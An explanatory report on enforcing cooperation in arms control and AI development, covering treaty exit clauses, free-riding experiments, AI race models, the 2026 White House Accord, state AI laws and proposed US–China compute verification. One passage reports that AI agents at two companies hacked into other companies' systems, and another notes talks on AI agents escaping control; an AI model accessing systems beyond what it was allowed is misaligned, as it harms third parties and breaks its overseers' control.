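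The risk to a state of binding itself depends heavily on how bad the outcome could be if circumstances changed. Suppose a state under a binding agreement gets the usual payoff of 2.5, unless a country outside the agreement overtakes it, in which case it gets 0.6. Racing gives it 1.0 either way. The state would accept the agreement if it put the chance of being overtaken below 79%. If being overtaken were a catastrophe worth −10, it would refuse once it put that chance above 12%.

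Exit clauses reduce how much freedom a state gives up by joining an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The other members lose little if they can respond as soon as they receive notice, but a state can use its membership to prepare to build the banned weapons before it gives notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, after years of access to civilian nuclear technology, and tested a bomb in 2006.

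States can also keep some freedom through their own laws. When the United States implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. This power makes joining safer for the state that has it, but it weakens the treaty. Other members can claim the same right, and a refusal would look much the same whether a site held a legitimate secret or a banned weapon.

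### Leaving punishment to others

A second-order free rider benefits from the punishment of cheats but leaves others to pay for it. (A first-order free rider breaks the agreement itself.) Suppose that ten countries each gain 0.5 if two rivals keep an agreement, and that punishing a cheat costs 2 in total. Together the ten gain 5, so punishment is worthwhile, and an equal share would cost each country only 0.2. But a country that expects the other nine to pay can gain its 0.5 without contributing. If it expects nobody else to pay, it would have to spend 2 to gain 0.5. In both cases, it does best to contribute nothing.

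The countries could punish those that don't contribute, but punishing them is also a burden, and each country would again prefer that others bore it. In practice the problem may shrink at each step, since paying dues is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a weapon. And if the threat of punishment works, nobody has to carry it out. Monitoring, however, requires paying inspectors even when everyone complies.

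Free riding on other members' payments is mainly a problem in larger groups. If only two rivals fund an inspectorate, neither can stop paying and expect the other to keep the agreement going. Japan, South Korea and Australia pay the IAEA on time and in full, and Carlson and Tilemann say the United States and China exploit this.

### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters usually study this with a public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common project. The experimenter increases the project's total and divides it equally, so the group earns most if everyone contributes everything. But each member gets back less than one unit for each unit they contribute, so they earn more by keeping the money.

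Yamagishi (1986), in *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*, tested whether people would pay for a system of fines. In 48 groups of four, members could contribute to a common project and pay into a punishment fund, which financed a fine on whoever had contributed least to the project. The fine was larger relative to the fund in some groups than in others. Members paid into the fund, and contributions to the project rose, especially where the fines were heavy. People who generally distrusted others gave little to the project when there were no fines, but they were willing to support the fund. Yamagishi argued that people who want cooperation but doubt it will happen voluntarily turn to sanctions. Distrustful rivals may therefore want an enforcer more than friendly ones do, if they believe it will work.

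*The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006) reports an experiment in which 84 participants chose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward or punish each other. Punishing cost one token and took three from the target. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than 90% belonged to it and contributed almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group fell to nothing.

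Many newcomers to the group with sanctions had contributed little before they moved, yet they soon contributed and punished like its other members. As contributions rose, members had fewer people to punish, so punishing added very little to their costs. This is an encouraging result for solving second-order free riding, but participants who stayed outside the group could not injure anyone inside it, whereas a state that leaves or stays outside an arms agreement can keep building weapons. The agreement's members cannot wait 30 rounds for that state to see the advantages of joining.

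Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, studied groups of four students who could set up an institution that made its members contribute everything. Each player first decided whether to take part. Those who did then voted, and the institution was set up only if they all agreed. They shared its cost, while players who stayed out could keep their money. The table shows the payoffs when each player starts with 20 tokens and each token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. It leaves out the small cost of the institution and assumes that outsiders contribute nothing.

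| Members | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 4 | 32 | – |

Three players who cared only about money would accept an institution without the fourth, since they would earn 24 rather than 20. In the experiment, players often voted such institutions down because they did not want an outsider to profit from their contributions. Institutions that included everyone did form, and they raised cooperation and earnings, much as in Cherry and McEvoy's deposit experiment.

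Governments sometimes act in a similar way. When the United States left the INF Treaty, American officials objected both to Russian cheating and to China's freedom to build the missiles the treaty banned. That freedom was a military danger to the United States as well as an unfair advantage, so the case for including everyone is probably stronger in arms control than in the laboratory.

*An Economic Experiment Reveals That Humans Prefer Pool Punishment to Maintain the Commons* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) compared two ways of organizing punishment. Participants could punish others individually after seeing what they had done, or pay in advance into a pool that punished on their behalf. The pool resembles a police force or an inspectorate in that its supporters pay even when nobody cheats. Individual punishment seems cheaper because it costs nothing if nobody cheats.

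Most participants nevertheless chose the pool when it also punished people who contributed to the common project but not to the pool. Once enough of them supported it, anyone who stopped paying faced a fine. This suggests that an enforcement body needs a way to penalize members who don't pay for it. The IAEA's threat to take away a member's vote after two years of unpaid dues is a weak penalty of this kind, and it matters least to governments with other sources of influence.

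None of these experiments relies on a punisher from outside the group. Fehr and Fischbacher (2004) tested outside punishment in *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms*. An observer with nothing to gain watched two people play a prisoner's dilemma and could pay to reduce either player's earnings. Nearly half of the observers punished a player who defected against a cooperative partner, but only about a fifth punished players when both had defected. People will sometimes pay to enforce a norm, but not reliably enough for a rival to rely on them for its security.

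### From students to states

*The Role of Self-Interest in Elite Bargaining* (LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues, 2014) offers some evidence on whether experienced officials behave like students. It describes a game in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The 102 participants came from policy and business and had an average of 21 years' experience. They rejected low offers more often than students did, so concern about unfair deals isn't limited to inexperienced people playing for small sums. But they were playing a bargaining game, not deciding for their countries.

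Results also vary from place to place. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compared results from the same public goods game with punishment in 16 cities. Average contributions ranged from about 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, many participants punished people who had contributed more than the punishers had, possibly in revenge for earlier punishment. Rivals who see sanctions as hostile acts could retaliate in the same way.

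Monitoring errors weaken the case for punishment further. In most of these games, everyone sees exactly what the others contributed. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment*, Ambrus and Greiner (2012) gave each contribution a 10% chance of being reported as no contribution. Groups that could punish at the usual rates then earned less than groups that could not punish. Groups that could punish much more harshly earned about as much as those without punishment.

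In the laboratory, the experimenter also acts as the enforcer and deducts any fine that participants vote for. Nobody can hide their tokens, veto the decision or attack the person who collects the money. These results are therefore better evidence on whether people will support an enforcer than on whether it could control a great power. Participants also usually start with equal resources, whereas two members of the IAEA must pay almost half of its budget and both have a veto in the Security Council.

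## Companies racing under a government

Companies that race each other inside one country already have an enforcer in their government. It can demand documents, fine them or close a data center, and no company can veto its decisions the way a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a resolution. But the government still has to decide which conduct to punish and find out which companies engaged in it.

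### Safe and unsafe developers

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) model a technology race between pairs of developers. In each round, a safe developer takes every precaution, at a cost of c, and advances one step. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and advances s steps. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, which the two share if they tie. In each round they also split a small market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. If an unsafe developer wins, there is a probability p_r that a disaster wipes out all its earnings.

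The table applies their formulas with s = 1.5, W = 100, B = 10,000, b = 4 and c = 1. Payoffs are averages per round, so finishing sooner raises the payoff.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 0.6 | 137 | 69 |
| 60% | 51 | 0.6 | 61 | 31 |
| 75% | 51 | 0.6 | 38 | 19 |
| 90% | 51 | 0.6 | 15 | 8 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma, like the running example, when the risk is 60%, and a stag hunt when it is 75%. Even in the stag hunt, a developer with no idea what its rival will do earns more on average by being unsafe.

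In this model, 100 developers choose strategies by imitation rather than by working out the best one. Each occasionally compares its payoff with another's, and the more the other has earned, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. If the prize is large, unsafe conduct spreads when p_r is below 1 − 1/(3s), which is 78% in the example, but developers as a group earn more from safety once p_r is above 1 − 1/s, or 33%. Between these limits, developers end up unsafe although they would all earn more if they were safe.

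Reciprocity does not solve this problem. A developer that starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move falls half a step behind an unsafe rival in the first round, never catches up, and loses the whole prize. This result depends on the winner taking everything. The 2026 review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* notes that most existing models assume this, although the market for advanced AI may have room for several products.

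### When sanctions help and when they suppress innovation

Han and colleagues then add safe developers that slow down a rival after seeing it act unsafely, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share knowledge with it. If punishing slows the punisher as much as the target, a sanction that halves the unsafe developer's speed lets punishers do better than unsafe developers once the risk is above about 67%, compared with 78% for safe developers that never punish. A sanction that removes three quarters of the speed lowers the threshold to about 56%. One that stops both sides completely lowers it to 33%, so punishers do better across the whole range of risk levels where safe development needs support.

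Punishers don't stay dominant permanently, however strong the sanction is. Once unsafe developers have disappeared, safe developers that never punish earn as much as punishers and can replace them by chance. Unsafe developers then spread again. This problem is called second-order free riding, and a government avoids it by paying for enforcement out of taxes.

A government can also punish without slowing itself down, but powerful sanctions of this kind have a drawback in this model. If a fine or a court order cuts an unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, safe developers win the race at any level of risk. At a 10% risk, they earn 51 each, when they could have earned 69 by skipping the precautions. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

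In the example, the "low-risk" conduct that sanctions suppress includes races with up to a 33% chance of disaster, because the model counts only the developers' own losses. If a disaster also hurts the public, racing without precautions at a 10% risk is worse overall when that harm exceeds about 2.4 times the prize. A regulator worried about large accidents should therefore set the risk threshold much lower than the model's.

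In the model, rewards for safe conduct avoid over-regulation because they don't stop anyone from taking risks when the danger is low. But where unsafe conduct is a problem, rewards usually reduce it less than sanctions do. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody yet knows how dangerous a technology is, and sanctions when the danger is clearly high.

### Pledges with penalties

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) look for a rule that works even if the regulator doesn't know the risk. Before a race, each developer can offer to pledge safe conduct, and the pledge takes effect only if both make it. The other developer or an outside institution slows down any developer that breaks the pledge. Developers that refuse to pledge can skip precautions without penalty.

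Most importantly, developers willing to pledge usually race too if their rival refuses. At a 60% risk, refusing therefore yields 31, the payoff when both are unsafe, instead of the 61 from exploiting a safe rival. Pledging yields 51, so both pledge. At a 10% risk, refusing yields 69 and neither pledges. The developers' choices show whether precautions are worthwhile for them, and the regulator only has to punish broken pledges.

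Without a penalty, the pledge fails when the risk is 60%, because a developer could sign it, cheat and receive a payoff of 61. A sanction that slows a cheating developer by one step per round makes it slower than a safe rival, so the cheating developer loses the prize. Under weaker sanctions, some developers in the population still cheat. The model assumes that someone notices unsafe conduct immediately, and it leaves the public's losses out of the developers' decision to pledge.

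Joining an agreement can be expensive. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) models two firms choosing between a lucrative new technology and an older one. They do best if they choose different technologies and share the gains. A third party can arrange this, but the firms split the cost of joining. The third party has a fixed budget for each firm, which it can spend on rewarding firms that join, rewarding those that comply or punishing those that cheat.

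The results depend on how tempting it is to cheat. In one example, complying is worth 1.0 and cheating a compliant partner is worth 1.5, so a reward of 1 for compliance exceeds the 0.5 gained by cheating. In another, the payoffs are 2.5 and 4.5, and the same reward is smaller than the gain of 2. The simulations show almost complete coordination in the first case and little in the second. Rewards outperformed punishment in most conditions, by as much as 31 percentage points in the first example, but punishment was up to about 7 points better in the second. The model includes no disasters or unsafe conduct, so its results are more relevant to recruiting members for a voluntary scheme than to making AI safe.

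People who play the race for money also react more to their rival than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, participants were no safer at 90% than at 60%. In unplanned analyses of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one, and falling behind also tended to make people less careful. The participants were not running companies, but if executives react the same way, a credible report that a rival is being careful could do more for safety than another warning about the risks.

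### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Two of them had earlier reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies promised to work to keep their AI systems from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways, and to let independent auditors assess whether the AI systems work as intended.

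President Trump called the one-page Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The Accord mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Amodei said the Accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

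The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, says that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026. The companies must have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by the same date. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

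The table compares the Accord with state laws and with METR's recent review of Anthropic.

| Arrangement | Who observes | Who judges | Who punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The company's own team and an auditor it hires | A committee of the company's board | Nobody named |
| California's SB 53 | The company, which must report incidents within 15 days, and protected whistleblowers | The state attorney general and the courts | The courts, through fines |
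| New York's RAISE Act | The company, which must report critical incidents within 72 hours | The state attorney general and the courts | The courts, through fines |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company and, from 2028, an independent auditor every year | State authorities | State authorities |
| METR's review of Anthropic | METR, using internal company data | METR, in a published report | Nobody |

In the pledge model, the Accord corresponds to a promise without a penalty. It could still change behavior if companies fear embarrassment or expect Congress to act when they fail to keep it. The lack of a penalty also makes it easier to get six competitors to sign, and outsiders can check whether the companies meet the deadlines. But the Accord itself would not penalize a company that cut corners because it expected to gain a decisive lead.

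The federal government could add penalties later. Its other scheme, a framework for reviewing frontier models before release, is also voluntary. An executive order set it up in June 2026, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump has also considered a 10-person board to police AI safety. But a government may not be willing to punish companies. The Straits Times notes that AI executives and investors were among the largest individual donors in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, to which OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million.

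### State laws

The states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. New York will impose a similar duty from January 2027 on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

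SB 53 comes closest to a pledge backed by a penalty, because California can fine a company that breaks the framework it has published. But the company writes its own framework, so it can avoid fines by promising little.

The fines are also small. A company at New York's revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. If the state had a 32% chance of discovering a first violation, the expected fine would be at most $320,000, or less than six hours of that company's revenue. Skipping a week of safety tests to release a product sooner could easily earn the company more. Lawsuits, lost customers and heavier fines for repeated violations may add to the deterrent, but most of these depend on someone discovering the violation.

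### An evaluator inside the company

METR's review of Anthropic shows how much an outside evaluator can discover with good access. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR used internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's own risk report from August had understated the acceleration.

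The public can't check this estimate properly and has to take METR's conclusion largely on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. This is the transparency–security trade-off between companies instead of states. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is a reason to trust it, but Anthropic controlled both METR's access and what the public could read.

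METR's outside measurement of the acceleration had no automatic consequence either, and Anthropic decided what it meant under its own safety policy. That policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. Five days after METR's report, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

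### Auditors paid by the audited

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune, objects that the Accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design its safety controls, or keep the most serious risks outside the audit. Desai wants auditors to disclose their business ties, publish their methods and accept outside checks on their work. Desai's company sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from such rules, but the Accord does have these gaps.

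A commercial auditor, like an inspectorate with only two clients, can be tempted to keep quiet about a breach. Suppose an auditor loses one client if it files an honest but damaging report, and all its clients if it is caught covering up a breach. If the clients pay equal fees, an auditor with only one client never gains by being honest. One that audits all six signatories gains if the chance of exposure is above one in six. Large audit firms with many other clients have more to lose from a cover-up, although their partners may still worry about losing their own biggest account.

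*Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators of AI companies and compares two ways for a government to pay them. The first is a bounty for catching unsafe companies, which attracts regulators while misconduct is common but pays them nothing once companies behave. The second is to pay every regulator and take the money back if the government discovers wrongdoing that the regulator should have prevented. Regulators then earn money even when companies behave, but the government needs another body to check on the companies. Under the Accord, the company controls the auditor's income and can end the contract after an unwelcome report, which gives the auditor an incentive to report favorably. A state could weaken that incentive by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

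### Who gains from the rules

Some company leaders want a stronger enforcer than the Accord provides. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. Amodei's plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

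Companies in a prisoner's dilemma have good reason to ask for this, since each can slow down safely only if the others do. But Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, for instance to keep out competitors. Compliance has fixed costs, so it burdens small companies more. A $5 million audit would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. Han and colleagues and Desai both favor some form of oversight, but they also warn that demanding rules can shut out smaller firms.

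The usual reply is to exempt small companies, as New York does with its revenue threshold. An exemption answers much of the objection to audits and reports, but it is less convincing for a power to block training. A new company could challenge the leaders only by training a model as powerful as theirs, and the rule would then apply to it too. A waiting period is harder to see as protection for the leaders, since it holds back whichever company is ahead and gives the others time to catch up.

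Capture can also produce rules that are too weak. Under the Accord, the companies set their own minimum standards and choose their own auditors, which protects them from stricter rules if Congress accepts this as enough. Even companies acting in good faith may prefer more danger than the public would accept. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do so whenever the expected loss of profit is too small to make them slow down. It is therefore better to judge a rule by whether it can impose a real loss on the companies that proposed it than by their motives for proposing it.

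### A rival abroad

A government can slow its own companies, but it usually can't inspect or fine a developer in another country. In the race model at a 60% risk, if a government enforces safety at home while a foreign developer skips precautions, its own company gets 0.6 and the foreign rival gets 61. If it lets its company race too, each gets 31. Strict enforcement at home can therefore leave a country worse off by this measure, even if applying the same rule to both companies would benefit everyone. This gives governments a reason to be lenient with their own companies, especially if they value national dominance in AI as much as Basu says Trump does.

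A government still has some influence abroad, because it can keep foreign AI products out of its market or restrict exports of the chips needed to build them. But it would be a rival, not a neutral enforcer, and it would have little evidence of what the foreign developer was doing. Han and colleagues point to treaties on climate, timber and fisheries, where sovereignty has made monitoring and enforcement difficult or impossible.

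Enforcement at home would still matter for any agreement with a foreign government. A state that promises restraint on behalf of its companies must be able to tell whether they comply. Under the Accord, the American government would depend on auditors that the companies themselves choose.

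## Proposed verification bodies for AI between states

No international body inspects AI development, though researchers have designed several that could. The designs differ in how much they would limit and who would enforce the limits. All go well beyond what the United States and China have agreed to so far.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The AI talks between the United States and China go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Beijing announced the talks as a formal result of the summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September during trade negotiations. Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel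 for warning each other of AI incidents. Both governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), set the next exchange for November at the latest.

It is unclear whether that exchange took place. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported in September that officials planned to meet in Shenzhen to discuss dangers such as AI agents escaping control. On November 10 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

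The presidents met on November 19. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Neither that account nor Bessent's comments after the trip, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mention a session of the dialogue. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or in the last days of November.

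The incident channel is also poorly defined. Berkowitz notes that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. The governments have not said who will staff the channel or what happens after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the two sides still have to agree on a definition of a major risk, rules on what to report and how quickly, and consequences for a side that fails to report.

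Even with those rules, each government would be reporting on itself. A country that is secretly breaking out has no reason to announce it, so the channel leaves the payoff T in the running example at 3.2. A prompt explanation could still stop one side from treating the other's accident as a hostile act. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

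### What the designs would limit

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, sorts possible agreements by how well states could verify compliance.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge about AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
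| Sharing AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting AI emergencies and responding to them | No | Maybe |
| Regulating what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very little | To a limited extent |

The United States and China have started with a pledge to keep humans involved in major military decisions. That pledge is close to a rule on AI-enabled weapons, which Harack and colleagues consider the hardest kind of rule to verify. Neither government wants a rival's inspectors examining how its weapons make decisions.

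Rules for data centers look more promising. A satellite can show how big a data center is and roughly how much power it draws, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To close this gap, Harack and colleagues propose putting simple devices built only for verification in each data center. The two sides would also set up a separate data center, with equipment both have checked, where they could analyze sensitive evidence without exposing it.

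The study deliberately assumes conditions that make verification difficult. It supposes that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover. Verification gets easier if any of these assumptions proves too pessimistic.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, has drafted an agreement that would halt work on superintelligence until someone can build it safely. Members would move their advanced chips into large declared clusters, and monitors would check what those clusters compute. The agreement would restrict large training runs. It would also ban some research, because better algorithms could get around a limit on chips. If a credible suspicion arose, members could demand an inspection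 within 24 hours.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an ideal agreement might let a project go ahead only after an international body approved the argument that it was safe. AI safety is still too poorly understood for governments to rely on such arguments, so the paper instead uses limits on training computation as a proxy for limits on danger. Inspectors can measure computation, but such a limit may stop a harmless large model and allow a dangerous small one.

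Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would begin their pause in 2035. If preparing to verify data centers takes five years, as Harack and colleagues' estimates imply, governments would have to start preparing by 2030. Verification would then have to get faster during the pause, because growing computing power shortens the time available to respond.

Shih, Song and colleagues, a group of researchers from China and the West, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* on November 24, 2026. They ask how governments could turn broad goals into specific claims that a rival can check. They discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. An audit by visiting experts would be an example of oversight, a mathematical certificate about a computation would be a proof, and a recording device built into a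 data center would be infrastructure.

The table compares the two most specific designs with what the United States and China have now.

| | Harack and colleagues' data-center scheme | MIRI's draft agreement | US–China channel and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Whatever computing the parties agree to regulate | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | Nothing |
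| What it observes | Work done in data centers | Chips, training runs and researchers | Incidents that a government chooses to report |
| Who runs it | The parties themselves or an international institution | A technical body and a council | The two governments |
| Who judges | Each member assesses the others | The coalition | Each government for itself |
| What follows a breach | Depends on the agreement | Sanctions, then cyber operations, then seizing or disabling hardware | No announced consequence |
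| States that stay out | Depends on the agreement | No advanced chips, and the same measures if they race | Not covered |

Of the three proposals, only MIRI's draft sets out every step from suspicion to penalty. Its measures would overwhelm a small country opposed by both the United States and China. But MIRI expects those two to be founding members, and if one cheated, the other would have to lead the punishment of a nuclear-armed state. Seizing the cheater's hardware could lead to war. Between these two countries, the agreement would therefore probably still depend on each one's threat to resume the race if the other cheated.

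Under MIRI's draft, a departing state must spend 12 months helping to neutralize its chip clusters, and it still faces penalties if it races afterward. This is much stricter than the exit clause of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a state that leaves in order to race has little reason to help disable its own chips, so the clause's effectiveness depends on the penalties.

### One check from start to finish

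Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 15 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. A developer wants to show that its latest run stayed within the limit, but does not want to hand its model to a rival. The numbers are invented, and the procedure combines elements of several proposals.

The developer first declares 10,000 chips at one data center, and inspectors count them and compare the total with the manufacturers' sales records. Over 90 days, these chips can supply 21.6 million chip-hours. The developer then accounts for all of those hours: 12 million for the training run, 8 million for answering users and 1.6 million idle.

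The total is right, but some of the work declared as answering users might have been training. If half of the work declared that way was training, the run used 16 million chip-hours and broke the limit. The inspectors therefore need evidence of what the chips were doing.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes collecting that evidence mainly with network taps, devices that copy the data passing between machines. The developer keeps the copies but gives the inspectors a "hash" of each one, a short code calculated from its contents. The inspectors can't reconstruct a copy from a well-designed hash, but if the developer later alters the copy, it will no longer match the hash. The developer has to hand over the hashes of all the copies before it knows which ones the inspectors will examine.

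The inspectors then choose records at random. To hide 4 million of its 21.6 million chip-hours, the developer would have to falsify about 18.5% of the records, if each covers the same amount of work. If examining a false record always exposes it, checking two records would give inspectors a 34% chance of catching the developer, above the 32% needed for deterrence in the running example. Checking 12 would give them a 91% chance. If the violation required falsifying only 1% of the records, inspectors would have to check 230 for a 90% chance. They can therefore check a very large data center by examining a tiny share of its work.

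The chosen records go to computers with no outside connection, which can repeat a recorded calculation and compare the result with what the developer declared. The jointly checked data center that Harack and colleagues propose would be one place to do this. As Lawfare, a website on law and national security, explains, one side runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can confirm that the right program and data were used but sees only the result. Here, the result is whether the records match the declaration, and the model and its training data never leave the developer's control.

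Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, might one day replace the isolated computers. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats them as a second option, to use if they mature.

A successful check covers only the chips in the inventory. The records from a declared site can all be accurate even if the developer's government has another 10,000 chips at an undeclared one. Finding those chips has to rely on intelligence agencies, chip sales records and whistleblowers. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise warns that developers' reports about themselves do not replace outside oversight. Daley argues that secrecy is not absolute either, because a long series of harmless verdicts can be revealing when combined.

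### Which parts exist

| Part of the system | Stage |
|---|---|
| Satellite images and intelligence on large data centers | In use |
| Export licenses for advanced chips | In use for some chips and countries |
| Hashes that fix a record in advance | In everyday use for other purposes |
| Network taps and software adapted to checking AI work | In development |
| Zero-knowledge proofs for the largest models | Not yet mature enough |
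| Verification devices throughout a country's data centers | Proposal |
| A data center that rival states have jointly checked | Proposal |
| An international body with power to inspect and punish | Draft text |

The verification mechanisms that work today mostly show where chips are, and most of the unfinished ones concern what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules for data centers within a few years with serious effort. Shih and colleagues are more guarded, saying that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research and testing.

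Engineers also need to know what governments want to check. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* was written by developers of verification tools, who hope to confirm claims like "this data center is running only a model that passed agreed tests". Some of their tools suit many rules and others work for a single claim, so they ask companies and governments which claims matter most. But governments are reluctant to accept a limit before they know that someone can check it. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban dealt with this by testing their network first.

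*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends that governments develop affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing secrets, and that they build an incomplete verification system early. That system would need legal powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps quickly once they had the will. An incomplete system might give false comfort in the meantime, but without one, governments in a crisis would have to invent the equipment and negotiate access at the same time.

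### Where the comparison with nuclear inspection holds

Nuclear inspectors check a state's accounts for missing material. Advanced chips suit this kind of accounting fairly well because they are physical objects, and a chip in a secret data center can't also be in a declared one.

The supply chain also makes AI chips easier to track. According to MIRI, American companies design the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them in a couple of plants. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that etch the finest circuits. Three companies in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the fast memory that the chips need. An inspectorate with these companies' records would know roughly how many new chips existed and who first bought them. Older chips also wear out, so any uncounted stock gradually shrinks.

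The accounts would still contain errors. If inspectors could trace 99% of a country's million chips, 10,000 would be unaccounted for, as many as the data center in the earlier example holds. Some would be broken or lost in storage, and the inspectors would have to decide how many missing chips justified an accusation.

Models are much harder to track than chips. Copying a model leaves the original intact, so nothing goes missing as it would if someone diverted plutonium. Inspectors can verify how a country uses its declared chips, but they can't verify that no copy of a model exists somewhere else. Stolen or leaked models therefore weaken an agreement even if every chip is accounted for, because a secret project that started from one could skip the most expensive part of the work.

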